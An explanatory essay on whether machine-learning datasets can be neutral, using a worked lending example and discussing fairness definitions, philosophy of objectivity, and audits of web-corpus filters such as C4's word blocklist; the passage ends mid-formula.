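# Neutrality in dataset construction: who defines it, and whether fair AI should aim for it

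## What "neutral" can mean for a dataset

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of recorded examples that a computer program uses to learn how to treat new cases. A bank's dataset might hold old loans and whether each was repaid, and the dataset behind a language model holds billions of web pages. The people who build a dataset settle many small questions, often by using a default, the option that applies when nobody makes an explicit choice, such as the standard source or the usual list of categories. Builders tend to describe such choices as neutral. Critics reply that a default reflects the viewpoint of whoever set it, and some add that a fair system may need an aim other than neutrality.

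Part of the disagreement comes from the word "neutral", which has at least four meanings in work on data and fairness. A dataset that is neutral in one sense is usually not neutral in another. Statisticians have had the same trouble with "representative". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) draws on an older survey by Kruskal and Mosteller and finds the word used with several different meanings. One is the "assertive claim", in which an author calls a sample representative to strengthen a point but gives no reasoning. Authors can easily use "neutral" in the same way.

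### How people make a dataset, and how a model learns from it

Work on a dataset starts with a purpose, such as tagging images or screening loan applications. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) places the choice of a fairness definition in this first phase, before data collection. Nearly all the curators in the study tied their definition to context. One said that race does not manifest in a South Asian country the way it does in America.

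The builders then need a source, and many use existing data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that data often come from records an organisation kept for control purposes, or from scraping whatever internet sources are available. Scraping brings in a lot of junk, so builders of text collections usually add a quality filter, which is a rule or classifier that selects documents for the training corpus.

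Dataset builders also decide which properties of each case to record. These properties are the dataset's features. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform. Its programmer would record the car, the driver, the driver's rating and the price, but would probably leave out the driver's happiness, which would interest a trade union, and the type of tyres, which would interest a repair shop.

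Some properties need human judgement, so the builders hire annotators to label the data. The instructions for annotators matter a good deal. In *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an interactive essay from Google's PAIR research group, the reader checks whether an image classifier works equally well on circles, triangles and rectangles. Annotators first have to name the shapes, and some are too lumpy to name easily. The classifier's mistakes seem to fall on different shapes depending on whether the annotators guess or tick "other", even though the classifier and the shapes stay the same.

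The target variable is the column that a model learns to predict, and it stands in for something people care about but cannot observe directly. Lenders, for example, care about creditworthiness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that creditworthiness is a construct that arose from the problem of how to extend credit successfully, not an intrinsic property of people. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that the target variable is often just whether the borrower defaulted.

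Builders may also leave out columns on purpose, usually those that record protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or race on which a law or policy restricts different treatment. The remaining columns can still include proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about an excluded attribute. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

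Finally, the builders split the records into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which it has not seen and which is used to measure how well it learned. Both sets normally come from the same process, so they share its biases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2011 experiment on image collections in which Torralba and Efros found that adding training data made a classifier less effective when the added data did not match the biases of the test data. A good test score therefore partly measures how well the model agrees with the builders' own choices.

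An algorithm searches the training set for patterns that connect the features with the target variable. *Classification*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares the ideal result to a lookup table. For each combination of features, the table gives the frequency of the outcome among people with that combination, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is the features and Y is the target. A lender can approve everyone whose score is above some cut-off. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, a cut-off of one half produces the fewest mistakes. No real training set has enough cases to fill the table, so the algorithm has to generalise from similar cases.

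### A lender with 1,000 records

A hypothetical lender operates in a town with two groups of residents, A and B. The lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom received a loan, and wants to predict who will repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Defaulted | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| Base rate (share that repaid) | 50% | 30% | 40% |
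| Share of the town | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here repayment. The two rates may differ because B's members have lower incomes or because the lender gave them worse terms. Weerts and colleagues stress that when a protected attribute is associated with a target variable, the data alone do not show whether the measurement is biased or the social reality is unequal.

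The lender would like to say that the file is neutral between A and B.

### Balance

One way to support that statement is to use the first row, where neutrality means balance, or equal weight for each group or viewpoint, whatever its share of the population. The lender's file is already balanced, with 500 records for each group, and its pooled repayment rate is 40%.

A learning algorithm usually minimises mistakes over the whole training set, so it can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. Adding records from that group gives those mistakes more weight, and Weerts and colleagues note that this can improve predictions for its members.

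*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) recommends roughly equal numbers of records for every combination of protected attribute and label. By that standard the lender's file is badly unbalanced, since group B has 350 defaulters and only 150 repayers. The lender could cut each of the four combinations to 150 records. The new file would have 600 records and a repayment rate of 50% in both groups, so the data would no longer show the difference in base rates, even though nothing in the town had changed.

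*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) illustrates the same difficulty with a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses by drawing lots. If each candidate has a one-in-six chance, the Republicans as a party have a four-in-six chance. If each party has a one-in-two chance, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper cannot be neutral both among candidates and between parties. A dataset builder balancing several attributes also runs out of records. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that Yang and colleagues could balance the people in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few images in each group.

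### Mirroring

A statistician might object that B is a fifth of the town but half of the file. Under mirroring, a dataset is neutral if its proportions match those of a stated population. This is what many people mean by a representative sample. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building machine learning datasets, defines a representative sample as one that has key characteristics in proportions similar to those of the population.

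The lender can turn 500 A records and 500 B records into an effective 800 and 200 without discarding any, by counting each A record as 1.6 records and each B record as 0.4. The pooled repayment rate then becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%.

That six-point difference can change individual applicants' scores. If the other columns are useless for prediction, the best score the model can give anyone is the pooled rate, so the same applicant gets 40% from the balanced file and 46% from the mirrored one. Weerts and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. If a cancer is more common in women and a hospital oversamples women to improve the model's accuracy for them, cancer will be overrepresented in the training data, and the model will probably give higher risk scores overall. Anyone who reads those scores as probabilities will misjudge the risk unless someone corrects for the sampling.

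The definition says "stated" because the lender has to decide which population the file should represent. Suppose B is 20% of the town and 30% of loan applicants. A file that mirrors applicants then has a pooled rate of 44%. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard make the target population one of the first things to settle, along with the characteristics that have to match. They contrast a sample that is a "miniature" of the population with one that aims for "coverage", meaning it includes every relevant part of the population without keeping the proportions. The lender's 500/500 file covers the town well but is a poor miniature of it.

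### Blindness

Most people outside statistics would probably suggest a simpler approach, which is to leave out the column or cue that identifies a group. This is blindness, which defines neutrality as not using an attribute. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning, which holds that a model without race as an input cannot discriminate on race. It adds that this check is the easiest to do, since one only has to read the feature list, and the hardest to defend.

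Deleting the group column from the lender's file changes neither pooled rate. The rate is still 40% if the lender balanced the data first, and 46% if it mirrored the town first. The 350 defaults from B remain in the file without their group label. If the file has a postcode column and the groups live in different streets, a model can still give the two groups different scores on average.

Blindness therefore constrains only the inputs, not the mix of people in the dataset or who gets a loan.

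### Independence

In the last sense, called independence, a result is neutral if it carries no information about an attribute. In symbols, P(R | S) = P(R), where R is the result and S is the attribute. Learning that an applicant belongs to group B, for example, doesn't change the probability that the applicant is approved. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates across groups, which computer scientists call demographic parity.

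Researchers on recommender systems use the word "neutral" in this sense. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Information Neutral Recommender System*, proposed an algorithm meant to guarantee neutrality "from specified information or viewpoint", and judged it by how independent its recommendations were of the specified variable. In *Recommendation Independence* (2018), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues explain that their earlier algorithms had only matched the average prediction across groups, which left information about group membership in the spread of predictions. For example, suppose everyone in group A scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.7. Both groups average 0.4, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves half of B and nobody from A.

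Independence can also apply to the internal summary that a model computes for each person. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, call such a summary a neutral representation when a second program, trained to guess the person's demographic group from it, does no better than chance. They tested several models on film ratings and synthetic data. Training for neutral summaries made the recommendations to different groups more alike, but the neutrality of the summaries was a poor guide to which model's recommendations were most similar across groups. Anyone claiming independence should therefore specify what is independent.

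For a lender, independence (also called demographic parity) means approving the same share of each group. Suppose the lender can predict perfectly who will repay. If it approves exactly those people, it approves 250 from A and 150 from B, or 50% and 30%, which violates independence. If it instead approves 40% of each group, or 200 people from each, it has to refuse 50 applicants from A who would have repaid and approve 50 from B who will default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the general objection that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership.

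No other choice of the same approval rate for both groups avoids the problem. If the lender approves 30% of each group, it refuses 100 good applicants from A. If it approves 50%, it accepts 100 defaulters from B. Rates in between produce both kinds of mistake, 100 in total.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a looser version of the rule, which requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Some connect that figure with a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. The perfect predictor fails this version too, because its 30% approval rate for B is 60% of its 50% rate for A. The lender could pass by approving all 250 good applicants from A and 200 applicants from B, 50 of whom would default.

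### Choosing between them

A builder cannot simply adopt all four. Balance and mirroring agree only when the groups are equally large in the population. Blindness interferes with the others, because a lender that has no record of group membership cannot reweight the file by group or check whether approval rates are equal. The choice between balance and mirroring also affects how many mistakes a lender makes when it enforces independence. In the balanced file, with 500 applicants from each group, every common approval rate from 30% to 50% produces the same 100 mistakes. A mirrored file of 1,000 applicants would have 800 from A and 200 from B. At a common rate of 30%, the lender's only mistakes would be refusing 160 good applicants from A, and at 50% they would be approving 40 defaulters from B. A lender that wants independence with the fewest mistakes would therefore choose the 50% rate if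 it used the mirrored file, but would have no reason to prefer any rate in that range if it used the balanced one.

Vassøy and colleagues suggest that definitions of fairness often divide according to whether one believes the data to be accurate or biased. In career recommendations, they write, one may argue that men and women now have more similar preferences than the records indicate, which favours a result that ignores gender. Where differences between groups have been more stable, it may be better to trust the data and make sure the system works equally well for everyone. The lender cannot settle that question from its 1,000 records. Someone has to choose which sense of "neutral" the file will satisfy, whether that is the lender, a regulator or an engineer who accepted a default years earlier. They also have to consider that none of the four senses may be the right target for a fair lender.

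## Can any dataset be neutral?

The lender with 1,000 records could make its file neutral in one sense or another, but not in every sense at once. Some critics go further and argue that nobody can build a neutral dataset, because every dataset depends on choices that the facts do not settle. Their arguments come from mathematics, feminist philosophy of science and the ethics of making mistakes. Each argument proves something, but usually less than people think it does.

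### The ugly duckling theorem

The mathematical argument is about similarity, because a model treats a new case like the old cases that resemble it. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe showed that counting everything two cases have in common, without favouring any feature, gives the same total for every pair, so the count can't show which cases resemble each other most.

Suppose a lender has three past applicants, Ann, Bob and Cal. A class is any selection from the three, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Each applicant is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Two applicants agree on a class if both are in it or both are out of it.

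| Class | Ann and Bob | Ann and Cal | Bob and Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | agree | agree | agree |
| Ann | differ | differ | agree |
| Bob | differ | agree | differ |
| Cal | agree | differ | differ |
| Ann, Bob | agree | differ | differ |
| Ann, Cal | differ | agree | differ |
| Bob, Cal | differ | differ | agree |
| All three | agree | agree | agree |
| Agreements | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The same is true for any number of objects. If there are n objects, there are 2^n classes. For any two objects, each of the other n − 2 can be in or out, so 2^(n−2) classes contain both and another 2^(n−2) contain neither. Any two objects therefore agree on 2^(n−1) classes, exactly half. The theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, the ugly duckling is as similar to the other ducklings as they are to each other.

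Lenders compare applicants by columns, not by every possible class, but which applicants look most alike still depends on the columns chosen. Say Ann has a steady job and rents her home, Bob has a steady job and owns his, and Cal has no steady job and owns his. With the columns "steady job" and "rents", Ann and Cal are the least alike because they differ on both. Suppose the lender replaces "rents" with a column for whether the answers to those two questions match. They match for Ann (yes, yes) and Cal (no, no) but not for Bob. No information is lost, since anyone can work out who rents from the new columns. But Bob and Cal are now the least alike, because they differ on both columns while Ann and Cal differ on only one.

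Nothing in the data shows that the new column is silly. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped his theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue". In the usual version, a thing is grue if people examine it before some future date and find it green, or if it is blue and they do not examine it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not show which word to use in predictions.

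Making some pairs more similar than others requires giving some classes more weight. If the class of people with steady jobs (Ann and Bob) counts three times, Ann and Bob score 6 and the other pairs still score 4. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes a general scheme for such weights. It treats a class as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to classes that short programs can produce. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the scheme favors short programs. At one extreme, only the shortest program matters. At the other, all programs count alike and all pairs are equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem.

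So counting all classes equally is also a choice of weights, and there is no obvious reason to consider it the neutral one. Short programs are not an entirely neutral standard either, because Imafuku measures length on a fixed reference machine, and some of the lengths would change on a different machine.

The theorem therefore shows that sorting things requires weighting their features, but it doesn't show that the weights are arbitrary. Someone who gathers mushrooms to eat chooses the aim of separating out the poisonous ones, but given that aim, facts about the mushrooms determine whether gill colour is a better guide than the day of the week. The theorem also has no political content, since it applies equally to ducklings, galaxies and loan applicants. A lender that gives income more weight than shoe size favours a feature, but whether it also favours group A over group B depends on facts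 about the town. Anyone who argues that political neutrality is impossible needs other premises.

### Neutral from a named viewpoint

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues applied the theorem to recommender systems in *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation* (2013). They were worried about the "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's name for the way personalised services narrow what people see. Pariser had noticed that after he mostly chose progressive friends, Facebook increasingly left conservatives out of its suggestions. The researchers reasoned that a recommender sorts items into interesting and uninteresting, and that sorting requires weights, so no recommendation can be absolutely neutral. They proposed that the user should name a viewpoint, such as political conviction, and that the system should be neutral only with respect to that viewpoint. It could still favour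 friends of a certain age or birthplace.

Kamishima and colleagues define neutrality as independence, with the user's chosen viewpoint, V, as the attribute. They train a model to predict ratings while adding a penalty, scaled by a number called η, that grows as the predicted ratings become more informative about V. They expect such a system to be less accurate because it has less information to work with. Their model also keeps a separate set of parameters for each value of V, so it uses the viewpoint to become neutral about it, which would not be allowed under blindness.

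The step from the theorem to the definition is loose, because Watanabe's theorem is about giving every class equal weight, while independence is about whether a result carries information on one attribute. A system can weight its features very unequally and still be independent of politics. A more direct argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a lender's decision has to be independent of everything the lender knows about an applicant. If the lender bases the decision only on that knowledge, the decision has to be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is always the same. The lender could therefore approve everyone or refuse everyone, or it could ignore what it knows and draw lots. All three policies are perfectly neutral, but none of them predicts who will repay.

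A builder who has named a viewpoint still has decisions to make. In *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015) consider a company that does not record applicants' ethnicity but could guess it from their addresses. They represent the viewpoint as a second predictor that guesses ethnicity, and call the main predictor neutral if its decisions correlate little with those guesses. Their basic measure is the absolute difference between the share of cases where the two predictors agree and the share where they disagree, which is zero if they agree exactly half the time.

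The measure can make a policy look far from neutral even when the decisions reveal nothing about anyone's group. Suppose the second predictor always identifies a loan applicant's group correctly, approval counts as agreeing with "group A", and the lender approves everyone. In the balanced file, the two predictors agree for half the applicants, so the measure is zero. In a file that mirrors the town, they agree for 80% and disagree for 20%, so the measure is 0.6 for the same policy. The lender therefore has to choose a population and a measure as well as a viewpoint.

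Someone also has to choose the viewpoint, and the proposals differ on who. In the 2013 paper, the user chooses it. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) instead uses an attribute specified "from a social or legal viewpoint", such as gender or religion in credit decisions. A reader who wants politically mixed news can reasonably choose the viewpoint alone, but a borrower who wants protection from discrimination probably does not want the lender to choose it.

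### The view from nowhere

A philosopher might trace the problem to the assumption that data could show the world from no viewpoint at all. *The View from Nowhere* (Nagel, 1986) gave this idea its usual name. On Nagel's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, people arrive at it in three steps. First, they realise that things cause perceptions by acting on human bodies. Next, they realise that the same things also affect other objects and can exist unperceived, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear. Finally, they try to form a conception of that nature that doesn't depend on any perspective. For example, a room can feel hot to one person and cold to another, while its temperature is the same for both.

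This conception is appealing because it offers a way to settle disagreements, as a thermometer can when two people disagree about how warm a room is. But the encyclopedia calls the prospects of a science without any perspective "fairly slim", partly because scientists need judgement to get from evidence to theory. Nagel held that the objective view has to exist alongside people's own perspectives rather than replace them, and that the two cannot always be reconciled.

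Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, attacks the idea much more fiercely in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), where she calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". She attributes it to people in an "unmarked" position, who are taken to have no standpoint. The same could happen with photograph collections if one of mostly American pictures were titled "Street Scenes" and another "Street Scenes of India", since only the second title names a place.

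Haraway rejects relativism, the view that all accounts are equally good, as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She argues instead that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Her reason is that people can be held to account only if they say where they are looking from, which lets others ask what they might have missed. She sees good reason to value the view from below, since people with less power are more likely to notice the trick, but says their standpoints are not "innocent" and need critical examination too.

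The lender's file certainly reflects the lender's viewpoint. It covers only people who received loans, so it doesn't show how refused applicants would have done. It records whether the lender was repaid, but not whether the borrower was better off. Yet 400 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, and a tenants' association checking the records would get the same number. The lender's viewpoint affected which facts are in the file, but that doesn't make those facts false. Haraway's argument is strongest against a builder who hides the selection or uses the file for people it doesn't cover.

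### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect the entries themselves. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

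Lenders face such a decision when they choose how probable repayment must be before they approve a loan. The cut-off need not be one half. Suppose that approving a defaulter is four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. If an applicant's probability of repaying is p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) from approval and p from refusal, so approval is better only if p is above 4/5. An applicant who needs the loan to keep a business open might weigh the two errors quite differently.

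Dataset builders make the same kind of decision when they turn uncertain evidence into a definite label. Suppose three doctors examine 1,000 photographs of moles for a dataset on skin cancer. At least one doctor suspects cancer in 150 of them, at least two do in 90, and all three do in 60. The builder could label 150, 90 or 60 as cancer. Counting every mole that any doctor suspects misses the fewest cancers, but using a model trained on those labels will probably lead to more biopsies of healthy people. A builder who follows the majority by convention also makes this trade-off, perhaps without noticing. Choosing how strict to make a quality filter for text involves a similar trade-off.

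The builder could improve the dataset by publishing all three doctors' votes and letting each user pick a rule, but the builder still had to decide how many doctors to ask and which photographs were too blurred to include. Rudner anticipated a similar proposal, that scientists report a probability and leave the decision to others. He thought that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers. She broadens his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, and completes his second argument by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. The builder of the mole dataset is in a similar position to those advisers.

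Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists need ethical and social values even in the internal stages of their reasoning. She disagrees with Hugh Lacey, who had warned that science without the value-free ideal would lose "all prospects of gaining significant knowledge". Douglas thinks that objectivity would survive, and that scientists could then discuss more openly what goes into their judgements.

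The mole example suggests that the argument applies to only some of a dataset's labels. All three rules label the same 60 photographs as cancer and the same 850 as healthy. The labels on the other 90, or 9% of the dataset, depend on the builder's values. The builder uses those values to decide how much evidence is enough, not as a substitute for evidence. A builder who labelled a mole as cancer to attract research funding would be falsifying the data.

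### What builders write about their choices

If choices like these are unavoidable, dataset builders could at least describe them. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) examined whether they do so in computer vision, the field that trains programs to interpret images and video. From a collection of about 500 datasets, the researchers sampled 114 publications, which described 113 datasets of faces, bodies and other objects. They recorded what each publication documented about collecting and labelling the data, and studied the language for recurring themes. They found four values favoured in the publications, each at the expense of another.

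| Favoured value | Neglected value | What the neglected value involves |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Slower and more thoughtful curation |
| Universality | Contextuality | Attention to specific tasks, places or audiences |
| Impartiality | Positionality | Openness about social and political influences on how people understand the world |
| Model work | Data work | Explaining how the data were made, as well as the model |

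Scheuerman and colleagues argue that when a publication presents a dataset without an explanation of the decisions behind it, users are more likely to take it for a natural reflection of the world. Most of the publications they examined focused on the proposed model and included little about data practices.

This is good evidence about how the field writes but weaker evidence about how people build datasets, since a team may have taken great care and then cut the details from a short conference paper. The four pairs are also the researchers' interpretation of the texts, and impartiality and positionality can go together. A builder can report where the annotators live, how they were recruited and what they were paid, and also instruct them to apply the labels the same way to everyone. Haraway's version of objectivity seems to require something like that combination.

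### Better and worse choices

Even if no dataset is neutral in every respect, some can be more neutral than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objectivity comes in degrees, and the neutrality of data seems to as well. For example, a recommender that is independent of political conviction but not of age is partly neutral, and it meets the request of a user who asked only for political neutrality.

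Choices that involve values can also have better or worse reasons behind them. The encyclopedia describes a dispute about this between the sociologist Harry Collins and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin. Collins studied early attempts to detect gravitational waves and found the reasoning circular, because physicists needed a working detector to know that a result was correct, and needed correct results to know that the detector worked. He thought that careers, interests and hopes for future work eventually settled the matter. Franklin replied that physicists have sound ways to avoid this circularity, such as calibrating the equipment and ruling out sources of error. Similarly, the builder of the mole dataset could test the doctors on photographs of moles that a laboratory has already examined. Although, in the encyclopedia's assessment, Franklin did not show that such reasoned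 judgement removes perspective altogether, it does distinguish careful choices from careless ones.

Another check is to change a default and see which findings stay the same. The lender's pooled repayment rate varied between 40% and 46%, depending on which population the file represented. The rates within each group stayed the same, because reweighting whole groups does not affect them. This is a modest version of what Nagel described, a quality that remains constant as the perspective changes. The check is limited because every version of the file comes from the same 1,000 borrowers.

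### A view from everywhere

Even if no single viewpoint is neutral, many combined might be. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models, starting from the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. Critics have long doubted that people can set their identities aside in this way. A language model has no single class, race or nationality, and it has learned from text by and about a vast range of people. Neuman suggests that its judgements might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere", which includes identities instead of excluding them.

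The paper's abstract, from October 2026, announces data comparing the judgements of humans, base models (which have learned only from the training text) and models with further training. Neuman also sets out tests that such comparisons should include. In one, the model judges the same policy with no assigned identity, then as someone rich or poor, and then without being told which position it will occupy. In another, the groups have invented names (Orins, Belans and Taves), and the researchers check whether the model's decisions change when familiar labels replace them. These tests are sensible, but passing the second would show only that a model's decisions do not depend on those labels, which is again neutrality from a named viewpoint. The model could still apply the moral assumptions of whoever wrote most of its training text.

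Neuman acknowledges that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce more of that text, that English has a privileged place in it, and that marginalised groups may appear in it mainly through outsiders' descriptions. One could try to correct this by giving some voices more weight, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a town is 80% A and 20% B, and a model has to compare two policies. The first is worth 10 points to each member of A and 2 to each member of B, and the second is worth 7 to everyone. If each person counts equally, the first policy has the higher average, 8.4 to 7. If each group counts equally, the second does, 7 to 6. The second is also better if the worst-off group has priority, as Rawls argued it should.

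Neuman likewise concludes that there is "no neutral answer" to whether voices should be weighted by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion. In 1988, Haraway had already objected to the underlying idea, describing "vision from everywhere and nowhere" as another form of the god trick.

Pooling viewpoints is more useful for finding out what a dataset lacks. Neuman proposes using language models as advisers, including to identify whose perspective is missing, and insists that the affected people must be able to correct the result. A ride-hailing company could also ask a trade union directly what its dataset should record, and would probably learn that it had left out the drivers' happiness. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give drivers' happiness.

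## Choosing and filtering the source material

People who build a training corpus for a language model cannot read a billion web pages, so they write filtering rules, or often borrow someone else's, and use software to apply them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) observe in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that researchers often treat this filtering as a fairly neutral preparatory step, although it involves a judgement about which text is good enough. That judgement affects whose writing a model learns from, and several teams have tried to measure how much.

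### From web crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. A program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. Website owners can ask a particular crawler to stay away by naming it in a file called robots.txt. Corpus builders extract the text from the saved pages and then narrow it down in several steps, whose order varies.

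Language detection usually comes early. A classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the builders discard pages below a cut-off, which has ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 in well-known corpora. A blocklist removes pages that contain a listed word or come from a listed address. Some quality filters set a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines, and others learn from examples of good text.

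Deduplication removes copies, which changes the mix of texts in the corpus even though it sounds purely technical. If 500 news sites carry the same agency story, that story counts 500 times as much as a blog post that appears once. After deduplication the two count equally, so the corpus mirrors the web less closely but distinct texts are weighted more evenly.

These steps remove nearly all of the source material. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied common filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl.

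| Filter | Text left |
|---|---|
| English detection alone | 28.2% |
| Limit on repetition alone | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the", alone | 50.4% |
| These and similar rules together (the RefinedWeb recipe) | 13% |
| The same, plus deduplication and a quality classifier (the DCLM-Baseline recipe) | 2.1% |

Much of the removed text is junk or in other languages. But the last row shows that deduplication and the classifier together remove about five-sixths of the text that passes the simpler rules.

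### A borrowed list of bad words

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a corpus that Google engineers made from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. They removed every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which has more than 400 entries. Engineers at Shutterstock, a stock photo company, had written the list to keep embarrassing words out of a search box's suggestions.

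*9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports Orr's 2022 interview with one of C4's creators about why the team used the list. None of the nine engineers was in charge of the data, and none wanted to define bad web content for everyone else. They felt that an existing list would keep their own opinions out of the corpus. Google would not have let them publish their own list anyway, and its lawyers had the final word on what the corpus could include. The creator called the result "the best bad option". This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how a default can come to seem neutral. The engineers avoided making a judgement by adopting one that Shutterstock's staff had made for a different purpose.

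*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the list of about 3.7 million addresses used to identify adult pages in the OSCAR corpus. Schools usually use the list to control internet access, and one named maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built C4 with and without its word list to see what the list removed. The list cut the number of documents by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut the text by 21%, from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents were therefore about three times as long as the others, on average. One likely reason is that a single listed word is enough to remove a whole page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

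The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were especially likely to appear in removed pages. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

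Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American Language (AAL), 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. AAL is a variety of English that many Black Americans use, and it has its own grammar.

The exact figures are less reliable than they look, because the dialect classifier was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAL read about 1,000 C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled AAL. The readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them, and in only 23% of the texts where the classifier was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Still, a separate program that detects grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving",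 found every feature less often after the blocklist was applied, so the direction of the result is probably right.

A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested the same list on individual sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 61.4% of those mentioning women compared with 47.3% for men. These are not rates for all sentences, because the sample excludes those that no filter flagged. A different list, of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

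Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. The filters' true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on.

### How a quality classifier works

Word lists are crude, so many builders use a classifier to score each text as a whole. OpenAI used one to filter Common Crawl for its 2020 model GPT-3. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description.

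As examples of "high-quality" text, they used 80 million tokens each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For contrast, they used 240 million tokens of random text from Common Crawl. Nobody labelled the pages individually. Each text counted as a good or bad example according to its source, so even an excellent essay counted as a bad example if it was in the random sample.

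The program counts words and short sequences of words on each page. It then uses logistic regression, which gives each item a weight, adds up the weights into a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose "was founded in" has a weight of 1.2, "according to" 0.8 and "my" −0.5. A page that contains each of these once has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A page that contains "my" three times and neither of the others has a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. The real classifier has far more weights, which the program adjusts until the scores separate the two sets of examples as well as possible.

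The rebuilt classifier could tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from the rest of the web with 91.7% accuracy on text it had not seen. This does not show whether it can identify high-quality text.

Finally, the builder scores every page in the crawl and uses the scores to decide which to keep. Some builders keep every page above a cut-off, while OpenAI sampled pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be picked.

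The score has an odd property. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

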